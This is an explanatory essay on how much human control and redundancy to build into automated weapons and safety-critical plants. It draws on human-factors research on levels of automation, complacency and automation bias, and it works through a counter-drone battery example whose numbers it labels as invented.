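# Setting and measuring the level of human control and redundancy in automated military and safety-critical systems

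## What human control and redundancy are, and why their level must be chosen

Human control of an automated system is the ability of people to determine what the system does. Redundancy is the provision of more components or people than a task needs, so that the system keeps working if one fails. Both are matters of degree, so someone has to choose how much of each to have. The designer of a power plant, or the officer who sets up an air defence post, decides how much of the work the machine does, what a person checks, and how many backups each part has. A check takes time, which is sometimes not available. A second operator needs a salary, training and rest. A spare radar costs money to buy and more to maintain. Leaving out checks and backups is cheaper and usually less safe, but adding them can also reduce safety, for instance when a slow check lets a missile through.

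Human factors researchers use "automation" to mean a machine doing all or part of a task that a person did or could do. Automation rarely just removes work. It also changes what the remaining people do, which is why Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, treated the choice of what to automate, and how far, as a design problem. Often the new job is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches the machine and intervenes when needed, instead of doing the task directly. Airline pilots do this for much of a flight, and so do operators in the control room of a chemical plant.

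Automation does not reliably save money either. *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for British legislators from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, cites experts who expect long-run savings because fewer personnel will be needed, but it also warns of high development costs and says armed forces may have to offer specialists higher pay.

Redundancy can be technical (a second pump, a second radar) or human, when a second person checks, repeats or must agree to what the first one does. Its value depends on the backups failing separately. In a common-cause failure, one event or flaw disables several supposedly independent backups together. Human control and redundancy overlap because the person who supervises a machine is often its last backup, so a decision about one is often partly a decision about the other.

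### What the loop positions leave open

People who write rules for automated systems usually describe the human's role in relation to a control loop. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop can veto actions that otherwise go ahead, and a person out of the loop has no part in individual actions.

These positions can depend on doctrine rather than on the machine. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, an essay on teams of soldiers and robots, discusses a weapon that can engage and destroy targets without supervision, but military doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. A change of doctrine could move that person out of the loop without any change to the hardware. One system may also have several loops. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, identifies at least three points of human control in a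 single drone swarm: the operator gives it an area to search, confirms what it has found, and authorises it to fire.

Saying that people are "on the loop" can leave out how much control they have over a weapon. One example is Phalanx, the gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles. An operator activates it and sets limits on features such as a target's speed and angle of approach. It then searches for, tracks and fires on anything within those limits, including friendly targets, as Schraagen explains in *Bounded Autonomy*. The crew is on the loop because it watches in real time and can physically disable the gun. But such weapons exist because they react faster than a person can, so the crew's power to veto gives it little control when there is no time to use it. People control Phalanx mostly by setting its limits and deciding whether to switch it on.

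Schraagen thinks this earlier control can be enough. He distinguishes the platform's freedom to select and engage targets from the mission, whose bounds people set through planning, design and testing. The philosopher Eggert objects that control before activation hardly proves that control is unnecessary afterwards. Schraagen replies that a weapon that strays from its bounds should have failed its tests. This argument relies heavily on the tests, but he concedes in the same chapter that test conditions often fail to represent the conditions of use.

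A civil plant can also fail when people have plenty of power to act. In 1979, the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down after its operators took actions that uncovered the core. An instrument showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, *Humans in the Loop*, 2023). The operators were the plant's backup against mechanical failure, but they depended on a faulty instrument, so their actions alone do not show that they had too much control.

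What the Phalanx crew lack is time, and what the reactor operators lacked was knowledge. The term meaningful human control covers both: people have the information, time, ability and authority to determine what the system does, so that they can answer for it. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, present a more detailed breakdown by a NATO team. The team's six dimensions are:

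- freedom to choose among the available courses of action
- the ability to change the system's behaviour, either live or through bounds set in advance
- time to decide and act
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system's state and of the reasons for its recommendations
- the ability to predict what the system will do.

Human control and redundancy are both matters of degree. Boardman and McNeish use the term "nominal human control" for cases where a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has little or no power over the outcome. Diplomats had already adopted the term in their talks on autonomous weapons.

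The list helps identify what is missing, but it sets no thresholds. How much time or understanding is enough depends on the system and the setting. A later NATO research group did not set thresholds either. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the group found broad agreement that meaningful human control is necessary, but differing views on what it involves in practice. It collected 17 possible methods for securing control and stressed that no universal solution exists.

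### A counter-drone battery with invented numbers

The choices are easier to compare using a made-up example, a battery that protects a base against drones. Its radar tracks flying objects, a classifier (a program that sorts them) flags some as hostile, and a person must approve each shot. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Feature of the battery | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Share of tracked objects that are hostile | 1 in 5 |
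| Hostile tracks that the classifier flags | 95% |
| Harmless tracks that the classifier flags | 5% |
| Share of all tracks that it flags | 23% |
| Time for one human review | 15 seconds |
| Time between flag and last useful shot | 40 seconds |
| New tracks on a quiet day | 6 a minute |
| New tracks in a raid | 30 a minute |
| Wrong flags that an attentive reviewer stops | 70% |
| Right flags that an attentive reviewer passes | 95% |

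Out of 100 tracks, 20 are hostile and 80 are harmless. The classifier flags 19 of the hostile tracks and 4 of the harmless ones, or 23% of all tracks, and about one flag in six is wrong. If the battery fired on every flag, it would engage 4 harmless objects and leave one hostile object alone. An attentive reviewer cuts the number of harmless objects engaged from 4 to 1.2, but also rejects some correct flags, so the number of hostile objects left alone rises from one to about two.

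Whether that trade is good depends on what the drones carry and whether the harmless objects are birds or rescue helicopters, so it cannot be judged from the percentages alone. The result also depends on the reviewer staying attentive, and people who review a reliable machine tend to check it less than they should (automation complacency). It also assumes that the reviewer gets to every flag. A quiet day brings 1.4 flags a minute, but a raid brings 6.9 a minute, which take about 104 seconds to review.

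A human reviewer who checks the classifier's flags provides some redundancy against wrong flags but none against missed ones, because a hostile object that the classifier overlooks never reaches the reviewer's screen. A second sensor or classifier might catch that object, but adding one has drawbacks.

Even the reviewer's loop position turns out to be arguable. In the usual military sense this person is in the loop, since no shot happens without approval. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify human roles by whether the person's answer can lead the machine to more than one output, and they do not count stopping the machine as an output. They illustrate this with a route planner:

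- A driver who gets one route, to take or leave, is doing "trivial monitoring".
- A driver who picks from several routes performs an "endpoint action".
- A driver who answers a string of questions, and may end up with advice to take the train, is in "involved interaction".

By that test, a reviewer who can only approve or refuse a shot is a trivial monitor, a role that Chiodo and colleagues equate with being on the loop. The label reflects a real limit, since this reviewer can neither direct the battery to another target nor choose a milder response. But it seems harsh for a weapon, where the reviewer's main purpose is to refuse shots. On the invented numbers, refusals spare nearly three harmless objects in every hundred tracks.

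### What the control is for

The value of the reviewer also depends on what the reviewer is there to do. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely state what they want that human to do. They distinguish nine possible roles, several of which are unrelated to accuracy. A person may be there to slow the machine down, to protect the dignity of those affected by a decision, or to preserve a job. For weapons and safety-critical plants, four aims matter most.

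The most obvious aim of human control is to catch errors. Michigan once used an automated system that accused people of unemployment fraud, and a later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that 44% were wrong among the cases a human reviewer had handled. The cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not cleanly measure what the reviewers achieved, but 44% is still a poor result for a safeguard. A system designed for this aim sends the reviewer every decision, allows enough time for each, and preferably provides some evidence that did not come from the machine.

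A person whose job is to catch unforeseen problems needs almost the opposite. In the battery, this person would notice that the classifier has begun to flag a flock of geese, or that a civilian aircraft in trouble is heading for the base. They need a view of the whole sky and a switch that stops everything, and a steady stream of individual flags would distract them. They also need to understand the automation. Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flaw in an automated flight-control system. Boeing had misled the regulator about that system, and the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about it.

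Complying with the law may require control at a different time. The law of war obliges commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm, and they can make much of that judgement before launch. Boardman and McNeish note that live supervision is sometimes impossible because the enemy jams communications, the required response is too fast, or there are more machines than people can watch. Commanders can then set limits on area, time and behaviour beforehand, along with conditions for aborting.

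Schraagen goes further. Drawing on the engineer Cummings, he suggests that using a Tomahawk cruise missile, which planners aim in advance, may comply with the law better than relying on an operator who makes life-and-death decisions under time pressure and with too much information. He also cites a warning from Crootof's earlier work that a rule requiring full awareness of the target area and the power to abort every attack would exclude whole classes of precision weapons and might increase civilian deaths. The argument is strongest for fixed, well-mapped targets. A drone battery faces moving objects that nobody has seen before, so a no-fire sector around the local airport would help but would probably not be enough.

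Keeping someone answerable is the easiest aim to meet on paper. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. Its captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let steering control pass between stations without the helmsmen noticing, which left the crew with less control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences, according to Crootof and colleagues. The researcher Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact. Avoiding this requires giving the answerable person real authority and recording what they knew and could have done. That person may well not be the one who reviews the system's output.

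In a raid, these aims compete for the battery's 40 seconds and for its staff. Reviewing each flag for the full 15 seconds catches errors, but some approvals will come too late. Letting the battery fire unless a supervisor objects frees that supervisor to watch for unforeseen situations, but it also lets through up to four wrong shots in every hundred tracks. If the base could add one person, the best role would depend on the aim. A second reviewer would help catch errors, an officer who handles no flags could watch for unforeseen situations, and someone at the planning desk the day before could help with legal compliance. Answerability might not require an extra person, only a clear order about who commands and the authority to go with it.

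## Deciding which tasks to automate and how far

Anyone deciding where the battery's extra person should sit has already accepted a division of work in which machines search the sky and people approve or refuse shots. That division is the result of what engineers call function allocation, the design decision about which tasks go to people, which to machines and which to both. Several methods exist, but none produces an answer by calculation alone, and researchers disagree about whether the best-known one predicts anything in real control rooms.

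### Leftovers and lists

The crudest method is to automate whatever engineers know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Hardly anyone recommends it, but projects end up with it when nobody deliberately chooses which tasks to automate. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the results as ironies. Nobody designed the leftover tasks to form a job, and they tend to include the emergencies that the engineers could not foresee. *The ironies of human factors* (2024), which applies her argument to the discipline of human factors, restates another irony, that a company installs automatic control because it does the job more reliably or more cheaply than the operator, and then asks the operator to monitor whether it works.

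This method would produce something close to the battery's present arrangement. Engineers can build machines that track and sort objects, so machines do that. The reviewer gets the flags, including errors the classifier could not detect, and has 15 seconds for each.

In 1951 a committee led by the psychologist Paul Fitts, advising on American air traffic control, listed the abilities in which people and machines each do better. It judged people better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago and exercising judgement. It judged machines better at reacting fast, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once. A designer who uses the list splits a system into functions and gives each one to whichever is better at it. The list later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines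 are better at".

Some of the list's entries are dated. It put pattern recognition on the human side, but the battery's classifier recognises patterns. The method also needs data that designers rarely have. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a 1985 review by Price, published nearly 35 years after the list. Price complained that such methods assume large amounts of human performance data that designers can calibrate to a new system's conditions. He said that these data did not exist and probably never would, and Jamieson and Skraaning think he is still right.

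Jordan had made a different objection in 1963, arguing that people and machines are complementary and that comparing them is a mistake. Once a task is described precisely enough to compare their performance, an engineer can usually build a machine that does it better. The comparison therefore tends to favour more automation and gives no guidance on what the person should do. He blamed the field's lack of progress on faulty concepts and doubted that more facts would help.

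Dekker and Woods argued in 2002 that automating part of a job changes the rest of it, contrary to the assumption behind Fitts's list. In the battery, an operator who no longer searches the sky must instead judge a classifier's output, know how it tends to behave and notice when it has gone wrong. They concluded that designers should spend less effort on dividing tasks between people and machines and more on how the two will work together.

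How damaging this is depends on how well designers can foresee the new tasks. They can add any they foresee to the list of tasks, but Dekker and Woods thought that designers often cannot foresee them. Fitts's list can still rule out some bad allocations, such as asking a person to plot thirty moving objects a minute by hand, but an allocation it does not rule out may still be bad.

### A level of automation for each stage

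Parasuraman and colleagues tried to make their method account for how automation changes the human's job. They divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A medical system could automate any of these by alerting a nurse to abnormal symptoms, combining the symptoms into a diagnosis, recommending a treatment, or delivering the drug through an automatic pump. Each stage has its own level of automation, largely independent of the others, so a hospital could let a machine make the whole diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment entirely to a doctor.

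The ten-point scale for the decision stage goes back to work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978 on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the machine gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto the action before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for approval or a veto, and the levels differ in how much it reports to the person afterwards, up to level 10, where it ignores people altogether.

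With the stages and levels in hand, a designer goes through four steps:

1. List the functions at each stage and propose a level of automation for each.
2. Ask what these levels would do to the people involved, in four respects: their mental workload, their situation awareness (whether they perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next), their complacency and their skills. Change the levels where the answer is bad.
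3. Ask how reliable the automation is, what a wrong decision or action would cost, and how easily the parts fit together. Change the levels again if necessary.
4. Repeat until the design survives both sets of questions.

The questions about human performance come first, so a design can be rejected even if the machine is cheap and accurate. This improves on Fitts's list, which doesn't account for complacency or fading skills. But none of the questions has a set threshold for passing, so two competent designers could follow the same steps and choose different levels of automation.

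### Two designs for the battery

The battery's designers might compare two versions. In the approval design, the one described so far, the battery fires only after the reviewer approves. In the veto design, it fires on every flag unless the reviewer objects in time. In both, the radar acquires the information, the classifier analyses it, and the gun aims itself. The designs differ only at the decision stage, where the approval design is at level 5 and the veto design is at level 6.

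The approval design gives the reviewer more work than the veto design, because every flag needs an answer. It also requires the reviewer to look at each flagged track, which should help with situation awareness. A reviewer with a veto can let ten flags pass without studying any of them, so complacency is a bigger worry in the veto design. The two designs differ little in their effect on skills, since neither gives anyone practice at finding hostile objects that the classifier has missed.

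The later questions concern reliability and the consequences of mistakes. About one flag in six is wrong and a shot cannot be taken back, which both favour requiring the reviewer to approve each shot. But a hostile drone that gets through may also do irreversible harm, and the reviewer cannot approve shots fast enough in a raid. The table shows the outcomes per 100 tracks, assuming that an attentive reviewer handles at most four flags a minute and that, in the veto design, every flag the reviewer does not reach leads to a shot. In the last row, the classifier has a fault that was not in the original example and flags half of all harmless objects instead of 5%.

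| Situation | Hostile objects left alone: approval | Hostile objects left alone: veto | Harmless objects engaged: approval | Harmless objects engaged: veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Raid | 9.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Raid with the faulty classifier | 15.9 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 33.7 |

On a quiet day, the choice between the approval and veto designs makes no difference if the reviewer is equally attentive under both. In a raid, the approval design fails to engage almost half of the hostile objects. The veto design stops most of them but engages between one and two more harmless objects. When the classifier is faulty, the approval design leaves the base almost undefended, while the veto design fires at more than 40% of harmless objects. A designer therefore has to judge which of these failures the base could survive, because the framework can't be used to determine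 that.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping a person in control of weapon release. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compares manual control with partial and full automation. In the partly automated condition, a computer located and identified the target and the pilot decided when to release the weapon. Tracking errors were higher under manual control than under either kind of automation, and people responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The study concludes that pilots should keep the final decision to release. The partly automated condition resembles the battery's approval design, but a quick response to a monitoring task is weak evidence that the same person would catch a wrong identification.

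### Authority, responsibility and changing conditions

Going through the stages one by one can miss problems that appear only when someone looks at the whole job. The engineers Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett addressed this in 2014 with five requirements for a workable allocation:

- Each person or machine can perform every function it has.
- Each can perform all of its functions together, including at the busiest moments.
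- The teamwork that the allocation demands is reasonable.
- The allocation suits the way the work changes over time.
- Someone has chosen the allocation deliberately.

The approval design meets the first requirement, because a reviewer can judge a flag in 15 seconds, but it fails the second in a raid. Designers who examine functions one at a time would miss this failure.

The distinction between authority and responsibility matters most for human control. In Feigh and Pritchett's usage, whoever carries out a function has authority over it, and whoever answers for the outcome has responsibility. If a machine has the authority and a person has the responsibility, the person has to monitor the machine. Task allocations often leave out this monitoring, even though it may take the person as long as doing the task.

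In the veto design, the battery decides to fire and the supervisor answers for the shot. The approval design gives the decision and the responsibility to the same person only for flagged tracks. The classifier alone determines which tracks go unflagged, and somebody still has to answer for any hostile object among them. The designers could let the reviewer see the unflagged tracks and allow time to check them. Alternatively, they could state that the reviewer does not answer for missed objects and name the person who does, presumably whoever accepted a classifier that misses one hostile object in twenty.

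Feigh and Pritchett's fourth requirement suggests that the allocation might change with conditions. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected drawbacks, such as losses of efficiency and safety, to the usual practice of fixing its type and level at the design stage. Adaptive automation changes the allocation in response to events, the operator's performance or signs of overload, while adaptable automation leaves the change to a person. Airlines have moved towards adaptable automation. According to an American aviation report that Jamieson and Skraaning cite, several airlines first ranked cockpit automation in rigid levels, then abandoned those policies because pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations. The revised policies let pilots choose the combination that suits the situation.

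The battery could require approval on quiet days and switch to the veto design when flags arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them. With the threshold set at four flags a minute, a classifier working normally would trigger the switch at about 17 tracks a minute, well above the quiet day's six and well below the raid's thirty. But a classifier that wrongly flags half of all harmless objects would trigger it at about seven. The fault would remove the approval requirement when approval was most useful. An attacker could also trigger the switch deliberately by sending up cheap decoys.

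A trigger based on the number of tracks would avoid the first problem but not the second. Letting an officer make the switch would help with both, if the officer has time and the reviewer knows which mode is active. The crew of the USS John S. McCain did not understand how their captain's change of mode had affected the steering, so the system should at least display the active mode clearly.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

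Choosing between the two designs would be easier if researchers could predict how a change in automation affects the people around it. The best-known prediction concerns the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does, counting both the number of stages it covers and how much it does in each. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, explain the prediction with a proverb about trees, "the higher they are, the harder they fall." More automation improves performance and reduces workload while the machine works, but makes matters worse when it fails, because people have lost track of the situation.

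Onnasch, Wickens and two others tested this in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if every step up in automation goes with a step up in the result, −1 if every step up goes with a step down, and 0 if there is no relation.

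| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages for both kinds of performance and for situation awareness reach conventional statistical significance, though situation awareness only barely does, and the average for workload narrowly misses it. All four averages show how consistent the direction of the effect is, not how large the effect is, because the team counted only whether a difference between two conditions was significant. A tau of −0.34 could go with a delay of half a second or half an hour. Individual results also vary a good deal. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, two found that it improved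 with more automation and four found no effect.

The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also select the action. In these, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery from a breakdown. The likely explanation is that people who choose the action themselves keep their knowledge of the situation up to date. This finding is the one most often used in design advice, but it deserves some caution because the recovery figure seems to come from only two of the six experiments, both with student participants.

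Even with the same classifier and the same human position in the loop, the battery's degree of automation depends largely on how the screen flags a suspicious track. If the screen colours the track red and the reviewer picks the targets, the machine has only analysed information. If the screen brings up one track with a button marked "approve", the machine has already selected the action, so even the approval design falls on the riskier side of the line between analysing information and selecting actions.

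The 2014 team rejected the rule that medium levels of automation are best, because each step up in automation seemed to add some risk when the machine failed. They advised that people keep at least some part in selecting and carrying out actions if manual recovery is a serious concern.

### The dispute over realistic work

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, accept that the pattern holds for simple laboratory tasks but doubt that it holds for complex work. They note that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that those four show little sign of the predicted trade-off. But none of the four was large. One had six participants, and another had three in each condition.

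In their main test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed operating crews follow realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised procedure system did varying amounts of the work. The trade-off model predicts that higher automation lowers workload and makes failures harder to handle, but neither effect appeared. Situation awareness rose with automation, although the model predicts that it falls.

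*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a set of slides, describes this experiment and three others. The level of automation was associated with roughly 30% of the variation in the crews' situation awareness once other factors were set aside (effect size 0.30, p = 0.05). An earlier experiment found that automated procedures improved routine performance, but found no effect on performance during failures, workload or situation awareness. Its participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, so it is weaker evidence about licensed crews. In a third study, the automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the data and found 17 probable cases of operators losing touch with the process, but after experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

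The remaining study gives reason to doubt that anyone can measure the degree of automation in real work. Jamieson and Skraaning had logs from six realistic scenarios that recorded how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often operators took over from them by hand. They combined these figures into many indexes, but none reproduced the levels that plant experts had assigned to the scenarios. They could also justify almost any classification by choosing a suitable index. The battery's two designs are easy to rank because they differ in a single step, but a designer comparing a better classifier that only sorts tracks with a worse one that also chooses targets would have no agreed way to say which is more automated. The 2014 team also acknowledged this limit, and no experiment in their analysis involved such a comparison.

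Wickens and colleagues replied to the 2020 paper with five criticisms. One is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during a failure. Another is that eight crews may have been too few to detect a difference. A third is that the simulated fault was a valve that did not close, while the procedure system kept working. A working assistant might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the model is about what happens when the assistant itself fails.

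Wickens and colleagues objected to measuring situation awareness by having the crews rate how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and only the second kind of knowledge would help in a sudden failure. Finally, they noted that the crews reported more trouble with being out of touch at higher levels of automation. That result was statistically strong and agreed with the model, but the 2020 paper gave it little weight.

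Most of these criticisms are sound. Eight crews are too few to show that there is no effect, and professionals' reports of their own difficulty deserve attention. The criticism about the valve is less convincing as a defence of the model's practical value. Many real accidents begin with a faulty sensor or component beneath automation that works as designed, as at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck and its indicator misled the operators. If the model covers only failures of the assistant itself, it will help power plant designers less than they might expect.

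Wickens and colleagues reasonably conclude that the question is open for complex work. Researchers still disagree about what designers should do in the meantime. The human factors researcher Kaber defended levels of automation in 2018 as handy and as the best the field has to offer. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a model with poor predictive value could mislead the designers of safety-critical systems, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. They report that nobody said yes when a speaker at a workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone found the concept useful.

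The battery's reviewer is more like a laboratory participant than a power plant operator. The reviewer works alone, perhaps with a few weeks' training, and makes the same brief judgement repeatedly, while a nuclear crew has colleagues, written procedures and years of experience with the process. The 2014 results are therefore a reasonable warning for the battery. Until the designers have tested the veto design with trained reviewers and simulated faults, they should assume that it will make a failed classifier harder to handle. That assumption would be much less safe for a system with expert crews.

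### When a person and a machine do better than either alone

Adding a person to the machine can make the result worse, though every design so far has assumed that it helps. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, in which people worked with AI systems of that time. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. It did better than people alone, but in many cases the AI alone would have done better still.

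The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, such as classifying an image or spotting a fake review, while tasks that involved creating something tended towards gains. The combination usually gained when people alone outperformed the AI, and usually lost when the AI alone was better. The systems are now old, so the average is of little use for judging present ones, but there is no obvious reason why the effect of who performs better alone would have gone away.

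In the battery example, which uses invented numbers, a reviewer who reduces errors with one classifier adds errors with a better one. Per 100 tracks, the original classifier alone makes five errors, counting both wrong flags and missed threats, and an attentive reviewer cuts the total to about 3.2. If engineers improve the classifier until it flags only 1% of harmless objects, it makes 1.8 errors alone. An equally skilled reviewer then stops 0.56 wrong flags but rejects 0.95 right ones, which raises the total to about 2.2.

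The break-even point is a false flag rate of about 1.7%. Below that, the reviewer causes more errors than they prevent, even if they are just as careful as before. This counts both kinds of error equally, which few people would do if the harmless object might be a rescue helicopter. If engaging a harmless object is ten times as bad as missing a hostile one, the break-even rate falls to about 0.17%. Under either weighting, the decision to keep a reviewer needs revisiting whenever the classifier improves. Below the break-even point, a reviewer may still be worth having to make someone answerable or to notice events that the classifier was never built for, but the base would then have to justify the post on those grounds.

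*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined how two aids combine in simulated air traffic control. One aid highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, and the other had a higher degree of automation. Having both could help when the more automated aid failed and the highlighting remained reliable. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to direct their attention.

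A designer of the battery might therefore keep a simple display beside the classifier's flags, such as one that marks tracks matching a known flight plan. The display should use information that the classifier does not. If both depend on the same radar and the radar is wrong, the reviewer will see them agree and have less reason to check further.

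## Why people miss the errors of reliable automation

If a classifier was right all last week, the battery's reviewer has little reason to check it today. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about operators in process plants, Bainbridge (1983) cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Watching for unlikely faults is therefore a job for an automatic alarm, but someone then has to notice when the alarm has stopped working.

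Bainbridge had little faith in the usual ways of keeping operators alert. Plants often make them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check a computer's decisions step by step if it processes more factors than they can, and faster. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and they have little basis even for that if the computer makes better decisions than they do.

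### How checking declines

People check a machine less when it rarely fails, other work needs their attention and most checks find nothing. The battery's invented numbers illustrate how rarely checks can find an error. With the original classifier, about one flag in six is wrong, so the reviewer sees a wrong flag roughly every minute and a half of reviewing. With the improved classifier, which flags only 1% of harmless objects, one flag in 25 is wrong and the reviewer sees a wrong flag every six minutes. Only one in 77 of the tracks that the classifier leaves unflagged is hostile. A reviewer who could see those tracks would spend about 19 minutes checking them for each hostile object among them.

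Inattention makes little difference while the classifier works. Suppose a reviewer who has stopped looking closely catches 20% of wrong flags instead of 70%. With the improved classifier, the number of harmless objects engaged per 100 tracks rises from 0.24 to 0.64. But if the classifier then malfunctions and flags half of all harmless objects, the inattentive reviewer lets the battery engage 32 harmless objects per 100 tracks on a quiet day, while an attentive one lets it engage 12. Reviewers learn how much attention the job needs from ordinary days, when close attention prevents only 0.4 wrong engagements per 100 tracks.

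Operators can also miss errors while they are busy with another task. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 in clear weather. The crew were busy with a cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

Attention also drifts when there is no other work. In the studies that Gouraud and colleagues review, people spent between 24% and 60% of their time thinking about something other than the task. In one simulator experiment, pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they had no interaction with the system. They had time to plan the rest of the flight, but tended to think about unrelated matters. Gouraud and colleagues leave open whether wandering thoughts cause people to check less or result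 from checking less. The battery's reviewer faces both problems, because a quiet day leaves time for daydreaming and a raid brings more flags than anyone can study.

### Missed problems and wrong advice

Researchers distinguish complacency from automation bias. Complacent people check a machine less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant, while people with automation bias use its output instead of looking for information themselves. If a system flags radar tracks as hostile, a complacent reviewer rarely looks at the underlying radar picture, whereas a biased reviewer may look at a flagged track but takes the flag as proof that it is hostile.

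The resulting mistakes also take two forms. In an error of omission, a person does nothing about a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when a hostile drone that the classifier didn't flag reaches the base. In an error of commission, the person acts on the machine's wrong advice. For example, the reviewer might approve a shot at a rescue helicopter because the classifier flagged it, even though the helicopter's flight plan is on the next screen.

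A machine's pattern of errors affects which of these mistakes people make. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reports that people who see a system miss problems start to monitor it more, while people who see many false alarms become slower to act on its alarms. The share of alarms that are correct seems to affect behaviour strongly only when it is below about 75%. In the battery, 83% of flags are correct and 99% of unflagged tracks are harmless, so experience gives the reviewer little reason to doubt either. The faulty classifier's flags would be correct only about a third of the time, which a reviewer might well notice.

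In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separately tested how people responded to wrong advice and to missing advice, each at the first failure after a run of correct advice. The first failure matters most for a weapon or a power plant because it may be the only one, and because the operator is on guard afterwards.

### The cockpit experiments

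Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. They gave people without pilot training three tasks in a flight simulation: keeping a moving marker on target, managing fuel and watching for engine problems. Participants who did all three manually detected more than 70% of the engine problems. In the main condition, automation monitored the engine and participants had to step in when it failed, while still doing the other two tasks, and their detection rate was substantially lower. Complacency was greatest when the automation's reliability was high and constant.

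When participants had only the automation to watch, they detected its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. Competing work made such a difference that misplaced trust cannot be the whole explanation. The result is hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's half-hour limit. A likely reason is that automation fails far more often in the laboratory than in real use, and people can stay interested in a machine that keeps failing. Gouraud and colleagues mention real systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use.

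Less reliable automation does not fully restore people's attention. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias in a basic flight simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes how they divided 80 student volunteers into two groups and gave one group an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Volunteers with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its recommendations even when valid instruments contradicted them. Those with only the instruments responded far more reliably.

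Experience does not seem to solve the problem, although students in a basic simulator might behave differently from professionals. Mosier and others reported in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and others, wrong suggestions from a computer made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms whatever their experience, though in this case the less experienced were more likely to follow the suggestions. Experience may help people recognise a wrong answer when they examine it, without making them examine more answers.

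Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and treated complacency and bias as overlapping effects of how people direct their attention. Under heavy load, people focus on the tasks they do by hand and pay less attention to those the machine handles. They found both effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice and simple instructions do not remove them.

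Operators of a reliable machine almost always see it get things right, so an experienced operator has more evidence than a beginner that checking is unnecessary. Telling operators to stay alert does not remove the other tasks competing for their attention, and every uneventful shift makes the instruction less convincing.

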